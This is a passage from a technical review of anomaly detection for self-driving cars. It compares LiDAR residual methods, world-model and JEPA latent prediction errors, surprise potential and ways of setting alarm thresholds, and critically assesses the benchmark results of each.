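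DoTA's labels mark traffic accidents, not perception failures, so they can penalize a monitor for correctly detecting a failure. If a detector overlooks a pedestrian who then crosses safely, DoTA labels those frames as normal, and a high anomaly score counts as a false alarm. An AUROC of 75% on DoTA therefore doesn't mean that a monitor has a 75% chance of noticing a perception failure.

### Errors in LiDAR point clouds

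LiDAR avoids some of these difficulties because it measures shape directly. Each laser pulse returns a point with a position in metres, and a full scan produces a point cloud. A forecasting model can use earlier scans and the car's known movement to predict how far each beam will travel before it hits something. If the model expects 40 m of clear road and the beam returns from 25 m, the error is 15 m, regardless of the object's colour or the lighting. But small misalignments can cause large errors here too. A beam that hits the edge of a lamp post in one scan may miss it in the next and hit a wall 20 m further away.

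The methods below reconstruct the current scan instead of forecasting the next one. In *Finding Outliers in a Haystack*, Faulkner, Haub and colleagues (2025) train an autoencoder on scenes without anomalies and subtract its reconstruction from the original scan. Reconstructing raw coordinates works badly in large scenes, because when a scene 100 m wide is scaled to the range from −1 to 1, an error of 0.01 amounts to half a metre. They therefore divide space into small cubes and reconstruct each point's position relative to the centre of its cube. Objects then stay in the right place, and errors appear as warped surfaces. A second network converts the signed and absolute differences into an anomaly score between 0 and 1 for every point.

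They tested the method on SemanticKITTI, a set of labelled LiDAR scans from German roads, with one vehicle class removed from training to serve as the anomaly. They measured average precision (AP), the area under the precision-recall curve. Adding the reconstruction step raised the AP of their own detector from 12.2% to 25.4% but lowered that of an older detector from 6.3% to 2.0%, so on this dataset the difference between the scene and its reconstruction helps only a detector that suits it.

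### How far LiDAR lagged behind cameras

A vehicle class left out of training is a poor substitute for a truly unexpected object. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, therefore placed objects such as buckets, chairs, ladders, surfboards and stuffed animals on real roads. Two spotters watched for traffic while a colleague placed each object and a fourth person drove past with eight cameras and a 128-beam LiDAR. The team staged 68 of the 70 sequences with anomalies this way, and the other two show objects they came across on public roads. They released 19 sequences for validation and kept the labels of the other 51 private as a test set. The dataset does not include collisions or strange driving.

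Anomalous points are rare in these scans. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) counts 87,499 of them among the 193.9 million points in the validation scans, or about one in 2,200, so a random score would have an AP of about 0.05%. The best of the first LiDAR methods, an ensemble of three segmentation networks, had an AUROC of 90.9% but an AP of only 6.9% on the validation set, and an AP of 5.2% on the test set.

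For comparison, Nekrasov and colleagues ran four existing camera methods on the validation scenes, using the front camera and only the LiDAR points within its view. The camera methods were much better at ranking true anomalies highest, with an AP of 26.6% to 37.1%, about four to five times that of the LiDAR ensemble. But when set to catch 95% of anomalous points, they wrongly flagged 62% to 78% of normal points (FPR95), compared with 37% for the ensemble. The comparison is uneven, since the camera methods came from an established line of research and searched only the view ahead, while the LiDAR methods were first adaptations of image techniques and had to search all around the car.

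LiDAR performs poorly partly because few beams hit a small object far away. The ensemble's AP fell from 8.5% at 10 to 20 m to 0.03% at 40 to 50 m. False alarms are another cause. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026), which introduced the LIDO method, shows the ensemble marking many road and building points as likely anomalies.

The networks also assigned strange objects to familiar classes with high confidence. In one STU scene, a network labels a chair on the road as a vehicle. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows an armchair that a network labels as road. Both labels are wrong, but a car would probably brake for the chair and drive into the armchair. STU counts the two objects alike because it labels unusual objects, whereas *Label-Free Model Failure Detection for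 Lidar-based Point Cloud Segmentation* (2024) looks for segmentation failures.

### Structure in the residuals

LiDAR scores have since risen steeply. In November 2026, Jiang, Cao and colleagues published the current best validation result in *Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection*. One of their two branches works entirely from reconstruction errors, or residuals. A pre-trained network first converts the scan into features, lists of numbers that describe the surroundings of each point. A decoder then rebuilds these features, rather than the points themselves, from six learned patterns of normality. The residual at each point is a list of 384 numbers, one per channel.

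The simplest score is the size of that list, but size alone ignores how the channels normally vary together. Jiang and colleagues use the squared Mahalanobis distance:

score = (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

Here r is the residual, μ is the average residual in normal scans, and Σ describes how much each channel varies and which channels rise and fall together. The paper adds a small constant to Σ for numerical stability. For example, if the residuals in two channels each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, then the residuals (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally large but score differently. (1, 1) follows the usual pattern and scores about 1, while (1, −1) breaks it and scores 20.

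The method then uses the car's position to align up to four earlier scans with the current one and averages the scores of matching points, so a stray high score in one scan has less effect. Because the alignment corrects for ego motion, that motion causes fewer problems here than in camera images.

The last kind of structure is spatial. The method averages each point's score with those of nearby points. A small network then predicts the type of feature at the centre from its surroundings, and the score rises if the actual type is unlikely there. The table shows the results on the STU validation set as these steps are added one at a time.

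| Score | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the residual | 68.9% | 9.84% |
| With structure across channels | 76.1% | 1.94% |
| With earlier scans | 83.6% | 0.85% |
| With neighbouring points | 84.0% | 0.70% |
| With centre and surroundings compared | 84.5% | 0.70% |
| With surface corrections | 85.1% | 0.69% |

Channels and time account for nearly all of the improvement. Even the plain residual has ten times the AP of the 2025 ensemble, so the features and training must account for much of the progress over that ensemble.

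The second branch is a classifier that learns from labelled normal points and artificial anomalies. During training, it receives the residual scores and gives extra weight to points where those scores are misleading. Jiang and colleagues also trained the branches independently and compared them at the same false alarm rate. The classifier completely missed 678 objects, counted separately in each scan, and the residual branch found at least one point on 249 of them. The residual branch missed 497 objects, and the classifier found 68 of them, which leaves 429 that both missed. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that both branches can miss anomalies whose features resemble normal ones.

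### Where LiDAR results stand

The next table compares these results with those of other methods on the same validation set. REL comes from *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) and NDP from Li and colleagues. COVAL is a 2026 method that trains on pairs of scans with and without artificial occlusions.

| Method | Sensors | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, 2025 | LiDAR | 6.9% | 37.3% |
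| REL, 2025 | LiDAR | 10.7% | 9.6% |
| LIDO, 2026 | LiDAR | 27.5% | 34.9% |
| ReinSeg, 2026 | LiDAR and cameras | 35.7% | 10.6% |
| NDP, 2026 | LiDAR | 74.2% | 1.4% |
| Residual branch alone, 2026 | LiDAR | 85.1% | 0.7% |
| COVAL, 2026 | LiDAR | 89.0% | 0.13% |
| Both branches, 2026 | LiDAR | 90.0% | 0.08% |

The differences in the FPR95 column matter a lot in practice. At the threshold that catches 95% of anomalous points, ReinSeg also flags 20.55 million normal ones, so only about 0.4% of the points it flags are anomalous. With an FPR95 of 0.08%, roughly 155,000 normal points are flagged, and about a third of all flagged points are anomalous.

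ReinSeg builds on LIDO and adds context from the cameras. Zhang and colleagues attribute 5.65 points of its AP to the images, which improved the result in 16 of the 19 sequences. Camera context has therefore helped LiDAR, but much less than better training has.

Artificial anomalies are probably the largest part of that training. Li and colleagues lift patches of road into irregular bumps and train the network to flag them. NDP reached an AP of 67.1% with only these bumps as anomaly examples, but 2.1% with only the objects left unlabelled in the training scans, such as bins and parking meters. The dual-branch method uses the same bumps and adds artificial boxes, cylinders and other solids. Even its residual branch is trained to keep the error on these anomalies high, so it doesn't learn from normal data alone. The bumps and solids look a lot like the objects that the STU team placed on the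 road, so the scores may be less informative about other kinds of anomaly.

The 90% is also a validation result, from 19 sequences that researchers can study while they design their methods. NDP fell from 74.2% on those sequences to 61.3% on the hidden test set, and Jiang and colleagues report no test result. LiDAR scores are now clearly higher than the 2025 camera scores, but nobody has rerun the camera comparison with newer methods.

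### A mattress falls from a truck

Suppose a mattress slides off a truck some way ahead, tumbles and comes to rest flat in the lane. The car behind the truck brakes hard and swerves. None of the methods has been tested on this scene, but their designs suggest what each would detect.

| What the model predicts or reconstructs | Likely to raise the score | Likely to go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole next image | The tumbling mattress, if it fills enough of the image | The mattress once it lies still |
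| Appearance and flow inside vehicle boxes | The hard braking of the car behind the truck | The mattress, wherever it lies outside a vehicle's box |
| Paths of boxes, alone and in pairs | The swerve, or two cars closing in on each other | The mattress, if the detector has no box for it |
| Depth and motion of the whole scene | A large object unusually close ahead | The same object far away |
| LiDAR features | A raised shape on the road, moving or still, by day or night | A distant mattress that returns only a few points |

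The vehicle-based models can detect the mattress only through other drivers' reactions to it, so they would miss it on an empty road. LiDAR registers the mattress itself, even after it has stopped moving, which is when the approaching car most needs to detect it.

A car that uses both sensors needs a rule for when they disagree. *Multimodal Detection of Unknown Objects on Roads for Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes a system that detects unknown objects in LiDAR data and then checks them with an image classifier. In one scene, the LiDAR stage correctly flagged a large box as an anomaly, but the image classifier rejected it. In another, the LiDAR stage flagged smoke that was invisible in the camera image. If the car requires both sensors to agree, it may dismiss the mattress as that system dismissed the box, but if it accepts an alarm from either, it may brake for smoke.

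## Predicting in a learned feature space

The LiDAR method of Jiang and colleagues measures errors between features instead of between laser points. Other models apply the same idea to forecasts by turning a whole scene into a feature vector, predicting the vector for a later moment, and measuring the distance between the predicted vector and the actual one. Researchers call these learned vectors latent, and the distance a latent prediction error.

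### The parts of a world model

Bogdoll, Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Potential of World Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, worked out how a world model could serve as an anomaly detector. They describe three parts, where o is an observation, a is an action of the car and s is the latent state, a compact summary of the scene:

- The encoder computes the current state from the previous state, the last action and the new sensor data: p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ).
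- The dynamics model predicts the same state without the new sensor data: p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).
- The decoder turns a state back into an image or a point cloud: p(oₜ | sₜ).

Together these parts can yield three anomaly signals.

| Signal | What the software compares |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | The recorded image and the image decoded from the encoder's state |
| Prediction error | The recorded image and the image decoded from a state predicted earlier |
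| Latent distance | The predicted state and the encoder's state, or the encoder's state and those of normal driving |

Bogdoll and colleagues match these signals to the levels of corner cases. They recommend reconstruction for changed surroundings, unknown objects and odd scenes. For the scenario level they recommend prediction, as Breitenstein and colleagues do. They consider features suitable mainly for changed surroundings, because fog and a large unknown object can both produce a state far from normal and can't be told apart by distance alone.

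One model can produce all the signals in a single pass, and they all use the same definition of normal driving, but the same mistake affects them differently. If the encoder leaves a pedestrian out of the state, she is also missing from the decoded image, and the reconstruction error rises. The distance between the predicted and encoded states may not change, because she is missing from both.

Reconstruction error has the opposite weakness, because it can raise false alarms about ordinary road users. The paper illustrates its idea with a scene in which a world model fails to redraw a cyclist, and the resulting error would trigger such an alarm.

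Real recordings also contain unlabelled anomalies, which a model would learn to treat as normal. Bogdoll and colleagues therefore propose training and testing in a simulator, where engineers control the weather, the objects and the behaviour of every road user.

### Forecasts that use the car's own action

A world model also receives the planned acceleration and steering angle, unlike the image predictors in the earlier sections. Bogdoll and colleagues point out that the planning software already computes a list of these actions. The dynamics model can predict a state for each action in turn, which is called a rollout.

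A planned sharp turn should then cause much less error. If the car steers left on ice but slides straight ahead, the error should be high because the observed movement does not match the steering.

The dynamics model can also sample several futures instead of producing one average. If one sampled future shows a cyclist waiting at a junction and another shows him setting off, the software can score the recording against whichever is closer, so neither outcome produces a large error. With enough samples, however, one may also resemble a dangerous event, which the software could then miss.

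Conditioning the model on the car's actions can also hide some perception failures. Suppose the car's perception system reports a nonexistent obstacle and the car brakes for it. A model that receives the braking command should correctly predict that the car will slow down on an empty road, so its prediction error would stay low even though perception has failed.

### A generative world model on simulated roads

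The 2023 paper contains no experiment, but Ollick tested the idea in a thesis the following year, and *UMAD* is the published version of that work. Both use MUVO, a world model that takes in camera images, LiDAR scans and the car's actions. It was trained on data from the CARLA simulator that contained no anomalies. The test used 16 simulated drives of 200 frames each, with an unexpected object, such as an animal, on the road.

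The table compares ways of scoring the difference between the recorded and generated images. MNAD is an older autoencoder that the researchers retrained on simulated driving for comparison.

| Score | AP | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNAD, squared pixel error | 6.4% | 89.6% | 62.0% |
| World model, squared pixel error | 7.0% | 78.5% | 60.7% |
| World model, difference in image features | 10.9% | 32.9% | 79.5% |
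| The same, averaged over correct object outlines | 29.9% | 16.9% | 83.2% |
| The same, with forecasts made one second earlier | 29.0% | 18.0% | 82.2% |
| Image features, automatic object outlines | 18.9% | 56.7% | 64.8% |

*UMAD* concludes from the first two rows that world models are better suited to the task than autoencoders. But the difference is small, and the autoencoder had the higher AUROC. MUVO also had far more training data than MNAD. Most of the improvement came from comparing image features instead of pixels and from averaging the score over each object, which requires accurate outlines. A car has to generate those outlines itself, and much of the gain disappeared when they were generated automatically.

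Forecasting one second ahead made the results slightly worse. All the anomalies stood still, so the experiment did not test prediction on strange movements, where it should be most useful. Ollick also tried a score that measures only the difference between earlier forecasts and the model's current image, without using the recorded image. Averaged over correct outlines, it had an AUROC of 49.2%, no better than guessing.

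Some false alarms came from ordinary cars and cyclists that MUVO had failed to draw. AP rose from 29.9% to 35.9% when Ollick excluded the classes that MUVO often drew badly, including cars, pedestrians and bicycles, from the evaluation. This helps explain the errors, but a car on the road can't ignore those classes. For comparison, Ollick ran Maskomaly, an anomaly detector built on a segmentation network trained with human labels. It reached an AP of 31.0% and an AUROC of 90.8% without being given correct outlines, although its FPR95 was 53.2%.

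*UMAD* used MUVO because it was the only published world model with both code and weights available at the time. Larger video generators for driving exist, such as Wayve's GAIA-1, but nobody appears to have published a test of one as a normality model on real roads. Outside road traffic, *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) forecasts the next latent state from an inspection robot's camera images.

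### Forecasting without drawing an image

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) leaves out the decoder. The AI researcher Yann LeCun proposed it in 2022 as an alternative to models that generate images. Versions for video hide part of a clip and predict its features from the rest. For a driving forecast, the hidden part is the future:

1. The software splits a clip into an earlier part, the context, and a later part, the target.
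2. The context encoder turns the context into a vector.
3. The predictor uses that vector to forecast the vector of the target.
4. The target encoder, a near copy of the context encoder, turns the real target into a vector.
5. Training adjusts the context encoder and the predictor to bring the forecast closer to the target vector.
6. After each training step, the target encoder's weights move a small way towards those of the context encoder. A typical rule is new weights = 0.996 × old weights + 0.004 × context encoder's weights.

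The slow update to the target encoder in the last step makes collapse less likely. In collapse, the model learns to give every clip the same vector. This is the easiest way to reduce the prediction error to zero, but it makes the score useless.

Once training is complete, the score for a new clip is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the target vector:

s = (1/d) × ‖predicted − target‖²

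Here d is the number of entries in each vector. For example, if the forecast is (1, 0, 2, 1) and the target is (1, 1, 2, 3), then d = 4 and the squared differences are 0, 1, 0 and 4. These add up to 5, so the score is 5/4 = 1.25. The score has no physical unit, and another model may produce larger or smaller numbers for the same scenes, so scores from different models can't be compared directly.

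### Leaves and children

A latent score can ignore fine texture that causes large pixel errors, such as the leaves of a tree in the wind. In a JEPA, any feature that depends on the exact position of the leaves adds error that the predictor cannot remove, so training favours features that are easier to forecast, such as where the tree stands. *Asleep at the Wheel* (Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque, 2026), which tests Meta's video model V-JEPA 2 for choosing driving clips, describes this as discarding unpredictable pixel detail.

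The training objective does not distinguish leaves from a child half hidden between parked cars, since both are small and hard to forecast. If the encoder drops the child from its features, she is missing from both the forecast and the target, so the distance between them does not reveal the omission. Reconstruction error cannot reveal it either, because there is no decoded image to compare with the camera's.

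Averaging an image's features into a single vector can hide a child even if the encoder registers her. Suppose a network divides an image into 256 patches, computes a vector for each and averages them. If the child fills one patch and changes one entry of its vector by 1, that entry of the average changes by only 1/256, which adds 1/65,536 to the squared distance between the predicted and observed vectors. Her effect may be larger in a real encoder, where patches exchange information.

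In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of safety research, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about latent models in general, which may compress information about a hazard, confuse it with something else or make it hard to check. They add that models that represent a scene as separate objects may miss rare ones, so this approach doesn't remove the problem.

### Scores from the tracks of road users

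Forecasting from object tracks instead of images avoids texture altogether. *Zero-Label Driving Scenario Complexity Detection via Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture* (Jaiswal, June 2026) does this with a small model of 1.3 million parameters and 1,322 five-second clips from nuPlan, a dataset of real city driving. Each clip has 50 time steps. At each step, the data include the position, velocity, heading and type of up to 21 road users, including the recording car. The model uses the first 2.5 seconds to forecast a vector of 128 numbers for the rest. The score is the distance between the forecast and actual vectors, without squaring or dividing by d.

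Neither the training nor the score used labels, but nuPlan tags its clips by situation, so Jaiswal could check which situations received high scores. Of the 58 tags, the table shows the five with the highest average scores and the three with the lowest.

| Situation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Stopping at a traffic light with no vehicle ahead | 2.008 |
| Starting an unprotected turn across traffic | 1.978 |
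| Starting a left turn | 1.960 |
| Starting a protected turn across traffic | 1.891 |
| Near a pedestrian on a crosswalk | 1.834 |
| Stationary in traffic | 1.522 |
| Near multiple pedestrians | 1.521 |
| Following another vehicle in its lane | 1.406 |

The four highest-ranked tags all describe the recording car starting or stopping a manoeuvre. The model does not receive the car's planned actions, so it has to predict when the car will brake or turn without that information. This explanation fits the table at least as well as Jaiswal's view that the score finds complex and safety-critical situations. The turns and the crosswalk fit Jaiswal's view, but the top entry is an everyday stop at a traffic light, and clips with several pedestrians nearby are second from the bottom.

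Jaiswal then counted clips with any of 18 tags as complex, which covered 577 clips, or 43.6%. Ranking all clips by score gave an AP of 51.2%, where a random order would give about 43.6%. The comparisons with other models make this small gain look smaller still:

| Model | AP | Complex clips in the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Trained JEPA | 51.2% | 56.1% |
| Same network with random, untrained weights | 48.9% | 65.2% |
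| JEPA without the slow update | 47.5% | 47.0% |
| Assuming that everyone keeps a constant velocity | 43.8% | 50.0% |

The untrained network achieved about 70% of the trained model's gain over chance, and 43 of its 66 highest-ranked clips were complex, compared with 37 for the trained model. Jaiswal attributes the untrained network's higher count to chance in a small sample, which is plausible. Chance could also explain the trained model's advantage in AP, for which the study gives no margin of error. The ranking also covers all 1,322 clips, including the 80% used to train the model.

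The study's evidence about collapse is stronger. Without the slow update, the gap between the highest and lowest tag averages shrank from 0.602 to 0.014, so every kind of clip scored almost the same on average.

### From Boston and Singapore to Miami

A second study, *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (Jaiswal, July 2026), examined how a model trained in some cities would score driving in others. It scaled the model up to 38.7 million parameters. The model still used 50 time steps and 21 road users, but the context grew to 30 steps and the target shrank to 20. The score was the mean squared difference given above, with d = 512.

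The test set consisted of 24,988 clips from Miami and Austin in the Argoverse 2 dataset. The nuPlan training clips came from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore.

| Training data | Clips | Average score in Miami and Austin |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan only | 63,000 | 0.273 |
| Both datasets, mixed | 63,000 | 0.228 |
| Argoverse 2 only | 200,000 | 0.264 |
| Both datasets, in full | 263,000 | 0.236 |

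Training on the mixed data lowered the average score by 16.5% with the same number of clips, and Jaiswal concludes that geographic diversity matters more than volume. However, the mixed model had trained on other clips from the two test cities, Miami and Austin, while the nuPlan model had not trained on either city. The mixed model's training clips were drawn at random from a pool of 63,000 nuPlan clips and 200,000 Argoverse 2 clips, so about three-quarters of them probably came from the test cities.

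The Argoverse-only result is the best argument for diversity, because that model trained on more data from the test cities and still scored higher than the mixed-data model. But the result comes from a single run in which training became unstable, and Jaiswal advises caution.

A lower average score also does not make a model a better detector, because each model has its own latent space and a collapsed model would have the lowest average. A useful detector needs a large gap between the scores of ordinary and unusual clips. The study did not check the scores against labels in Miami or Austin, so it is unknown whether the ranking of situations carries over from one city to another. The results do suggest that ordinary driving in a new city can raise the scores, so an alarm threshold chosen in Boston may be too low for Miami.

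Both studies also start from a ready-made list of road users, so they share the weakness of the box-based methods. A pedestrian the detector misses can affect the score only through the reactions of other road users.

### Surprise potential

A tense situation can pass without anything unexpected happening, and its prediction error will then be low. Ding, Veer and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios*, measure what could have happened instead. They change the path of one road user and calculate how much the forecasts for the others shift:

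surprise potential = D(F(scene), F(altered scene))

F is a model that forecasts everyone's path as a set of possible futures, each with a probability, and D is a distance between two such forecasts. In the best version, the software replaces the recording car's past path with short pieces of driving from elsewhere in the dataset, such as a lane change, and compares the resulting forecasts. If a cyclist's forecast changes a lot with the car's path, the two are interacting, and if it doesn't change, the cyclist is probably too far away to be affected.

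The choice of D determines whether a change in the predicted probabilities is measured. Suppose a cyclist will either continue or stop, and the two predicted positions are 10 m apart. The probabilities are 80% and 20% in the original scene, and 60% and 40% in the altered scene. A distance that compares only the positions is 0, since neither position has moved. Ding and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which also counts the probability that has to move from one position to the other. If the uncertainty around each position stays the same, 20% of the probability moves 10 m, and squaring the distance gives 0.2 × 10² = 20.

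To test the measure, five annotators each looked at 1,000 pairs of scenes from the nuScenes driving dataset and picked the more interactive scene in each pair. A model trained on their choices then ranked the whole validation set. The best version of surprise potential had a rank correlation of about 0.83 with this ranking, where 1 would mean the same order. The simpler baselines stayed below 0.3, including ordinary prediction error, measured as the gap between the actual paths and a learned model's forecasts.

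That result shows that prediction error is only weakly related to interaction, at least as people judge it, but not that surprise potential is better at finding corner cases. A deer that leaps onto an empty road may cause a large prediction error, but there is nobody else whose forecast could change. Two cars that pass each other on a narrow street every morning interact strongly without being unusual.

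Surprise potential is somewhat related to danger. Ding and colleagues divided the scenes into five groups by score and ran two planners on them. For both planners, the average time to collision (the time until a crash if nobody changes course) was shorter in groups with higher scores. Most false positives came from a fault in the forecasting model, whose forecasts changed too much after a small change to the scene.

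Surprise can also be measured by comparing forecasts made before and after new information arrives, as a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes. When a driver brakes hard, the car's predicted position changes at once, before its actual position has changed much. A score based on the change in forecasts can therefore react earlier than one based on how far the car's actual position is from its forecast position.

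### Six checks on latent error

Calling a latent error "surprise" implies that it rises when something happens that should not. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) set out six checks for that claim in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*. They use synthetic videos of simple objects instead of traffic.

A **readout** test checks whether the features contain the relevant information. The researchers train a simple classifier on the features to separate physically possible events from impossible ones, such as a ball passing through a wall, and test it on new scenes. The classifier was 57.9% accurate with features from V-JEPA2-G, a large version of V-JEPA 2, and 49.2% accurate with features from VideoMAE2-G, which learns by filling in hidden pixels. Guessing gives 50%. With either model's features, the classifier identified changes of colour and brightness with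 more than 95% accuracy.

The geometry test measures how far changes in appearance move the features, and whether they move them in the same directions as physical changes. In V-JEPA2-G, a shift in hue moved the features by 57% of the typical distance between unrelated videos at the first layer measured, but by 8% at the last. The overlap between the directions of appearance changes and physical changes also fell. Both V-JEPA2-G and VideoMAE2-G passed the test.

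All three models that take actions as input (LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM) had a higher prediction error when they were given a wrong action and the outcome stayed the same. A driving model that is meant to use the steering angle in its forecasts should at least pass this test.

Prediction error should depend as little as possible on changes in colour alone or on whether the video is a single repeated frame, but every model tested showed some dependence. In one task, a colour change raised DINO-WM's error by 0.050, while a wrong action raised it by 0.003. For V-JEPA2-L, a smaller version of V-JEPA 2, a single repeated frame had a higher average error than the moving video it came from.

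In some scenes but not others, V-JEPA2-G had higher errors for physically impossible events than for possible ones under each condition. The evidence was insufficient to show whether this was also true of the three action models.

**Calibration.** Does a threshold chosen on some scenes work on others? The researchers tested this only for V-JEPA2-G, where the threshold made frequent errors.

No model went through all six checks, and none had a supporting result on the last three, which test the prediction error itself under changed conditions. Passing the readout check shows only that a classifier can extract some physical information from the features. The prediction error may still respond mainly to something else.

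### A falling ball and a fixed threshold

The test of physical validity poses a difficulty that a car's alarm would also face. Hristov and colleagues rendered videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In each setting, the ball either stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling. With the platform, stopping is possible and falling further is impossible, and with the gap the reverse is true. V-JEPA2-G received the first second of each video and forecast features for the next three seconds.

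On average, the error was higher when the ball stopped, whether or not stopping was possible, so it depended on the ball's path rather than on whether the motion obeyed the laws of physics. The researchers then chose one threshold on 24 separate arrangements of the scene and applied it to 256 new ones.

| Setting | Possible events flagged | Impossible events missed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | 100% | 46% | 8% |
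| Gap | 38% | 1% | 88% |
| Average of both | 69% | 23% | 50% |

The score separated possible from impossible events with an AUROC of 88% when the ball was above a gap, so testing only the gap would have made the detector look promising. When the ball was above a solid platform, the same score ranked the events in almost exactly the wrong order. Changing the threshold cannot fix this, because possible events on the platform usually have higher scores than impossible ones. Reversing the score would correct the ranking on the platform but ruin it over the gap, so the software would first have to recognize which one was below the ball.

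A lorry that stops at a red light and one that stops in the middle of an open motorway may slow down in much the same way, but only the second stop is alarming. If a latent score depends mainly on the path, a fixed threshold will flag both or miss both. Jaiswal's June ranking had ordinary stops at traffic lights at the top, which hints that this can happen with driving data, although that model and its input were very different. Separate thresholds for motorways and junctions might help, but the map or the perception system would have to identify the setting correctly.

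The ball experiment used one family of rendered scenes and a model that was not trained on driving, so its 69% can't be taken as an estimate of the false alarm rate on a road. A driving version would need pairs of clips in which a vehicle follows the same path, with that path being normal in one clip and abnormal in the other. None of the driving studies described here includes such pairs.

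## Setting the alarm threshold

The system raises an alarm when a score exceeds a chosen threshold. In *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Bolte and colleagues leave engineers to tune this threshold on validation data. Their min-max scaling makes any fixed threshold unreliable during a drive, because one frame with an extremely high score lowers every later score.

The same scaling can also exaggerate trivial changes. If the first two frames of a drive have error sums of 500 and 510, the second scores (510 − 500)/(510 − 500) = 1, the highest possible score, although the error sum rose by only 2%. Every later frame that sets a new maximum also scores 1, whether it exceeds the old one slightly or tenfold.

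Researchers often scale each video's errors separately because normal errors differ from scene to scene. *A promotion method for generation error-based video anomaly detection* (Wang, Yang and Zhang, 2019) found that, in surveillance videos, normal errors were 2.6 times as high with about 30 moving objects in view as with about 10. A single threshold could flag the busy scene constantly or miss anomalies in the quiet one. Scoring each frame by its worst block of 30 by 30 pixels, instead of by its average, reduced the ratio to 1.6.

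### A threshold from ordinary driving

Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, avoid this scaling. Their monitor, SelfOracle, runs alongside a simulated car that steers by camera. Most versions of it use the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, and one predicts each frame from the frames before it. The threshold comes from the same procedure in either case:

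1. Drive in normal conditions and record the error of every frame.
2. Fit a gamma distribution to those errors.
3. Choose an acceptable false alarm rate, ε.
4. Set the threshold at the value that normal errors exceed with probability ε.

A gamma distribution describes quantities that are always positive and occasionally large. Its density at x is proportional to x^(α−1) × e^(−βx), where α is the shape and β is the rate, and its mean is α/β. Stocco and colleagues chose it because the sum of many squared pixel errors roughly follows this distribution if each pixel's error is normally distributed.

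For one autoencoder, the fit gave a shape of 15 and a rate of 392. The mean error is therefore 15/392, or about 0.038, and the thresholds follow from the curve:

| Accepted false alarm rate per frame | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.056 |
| 1% | 0.065 |
| 0.1% | 0.076 |

An engineer could instead sort the recorded errors and find the value that 1% of them exceed. The fitted curve is more useful for rates that are too low to count directly, such as one frame in 10,000. But the threshold for such a low rate depends on the far end of the curve, where there are few recorded errors to check the fit against.

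### Hundreds of flagged frames an hour

A camera that records 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour, so at a false alarm rate of 1%, the alarm would flag about 360 frames in every hour of normal driving. To flag only one frame in 10 hours, the rate would have to be about one in 360,000. A stricter threshold is not enough to solve this, because Stocco and colleagues found that at rates below 1%, correct alarms fell close to zero along with false ones, which made the monitor useless.

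Consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so a single event can account for many of the 360 flagged frames. A bend that raises the error for two seconds can produce 20 flagged frames in a row. If all the flagged frames came in runs of 20, there would be 18 false alarms an hour, or one every 3 minutes and 20 seconds. SelfOracle's evaluation counts repeated alarms as one while the car is still responding to the first.

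This dependence also makes the false alarm rate hard to check. Stocco and colleagues counted false alarms in windows of 30 frames, or about three seconds. With the type of autoencoder used for the fit above, false alarms occurred in 4.6% of normal windows at the 5% setting and 0.2% at the 1% setting. They regard this as evidence that the gamma distribution fits, but the close match at 5% is weak evidence because the settings are rates per frame, not per window. If frames were independent and one flagged frame were enough to flag a window, the 5% setting would flag 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, of windows.

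SelfOracle also smooths the errors by averaging them over the last few frames before applying the threshold. Suppose the average covers five frames, normal errors are 0.04 and the threshold is 0.065. A single frame with an error of 0.12 raises the average only to (0.12 + 4 × 0.04)/5 = 0.056, so there is no alarm. If the error rises to 0.09 and stays there, the average goes from 0.05 to 0.06 to 0.07 and crosses the threshold on the third frame. Like the Kalman filter in Xen, the average prevents the isolated false alarm but delays the correct one, here by two frames. Smoothed normal errors also vary less, so a threshold fitted to unsmoothed errors will usually flag fewer frames than intended.

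Smoothing the score across frames can hide perception failures. *Future Video Prediction from a Single Frame for Video Anomaly Detection* (2023) reports large jumps in the score between adjacent frames, mostly because the segmentation network had failed, and smooths them away. This is sensible for surveillance, where the aim is to find unusual events, but in a car, a brief segmentation failure may be what the monitor should report.

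### Adding up small errors

Cumulative-sum (CUSUM) detection accumulates evidence over time, so several moderately high errors can raise an alarm even if none is extreme. The simplest version keeps a running sum W:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + eₜ − μ − k)

Here eₜ is the latest error, μ is the normal mean and k is the slack, a small allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm sounds when W reaches a chosen level. Taking the larger of the result and zero keeps W from becoming negative during a long stretch of easy driving, which would hide a later problem.

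Suppose the normal mean is 1.0, the slack is 0.2 and the alarm level is 1.0. Each error then adds its excess over 1.2:

| Step | Error | Error minus 1.2 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 (alarm) |

A per-frame limit of 2.0 would never raise an alarm on this sequence.

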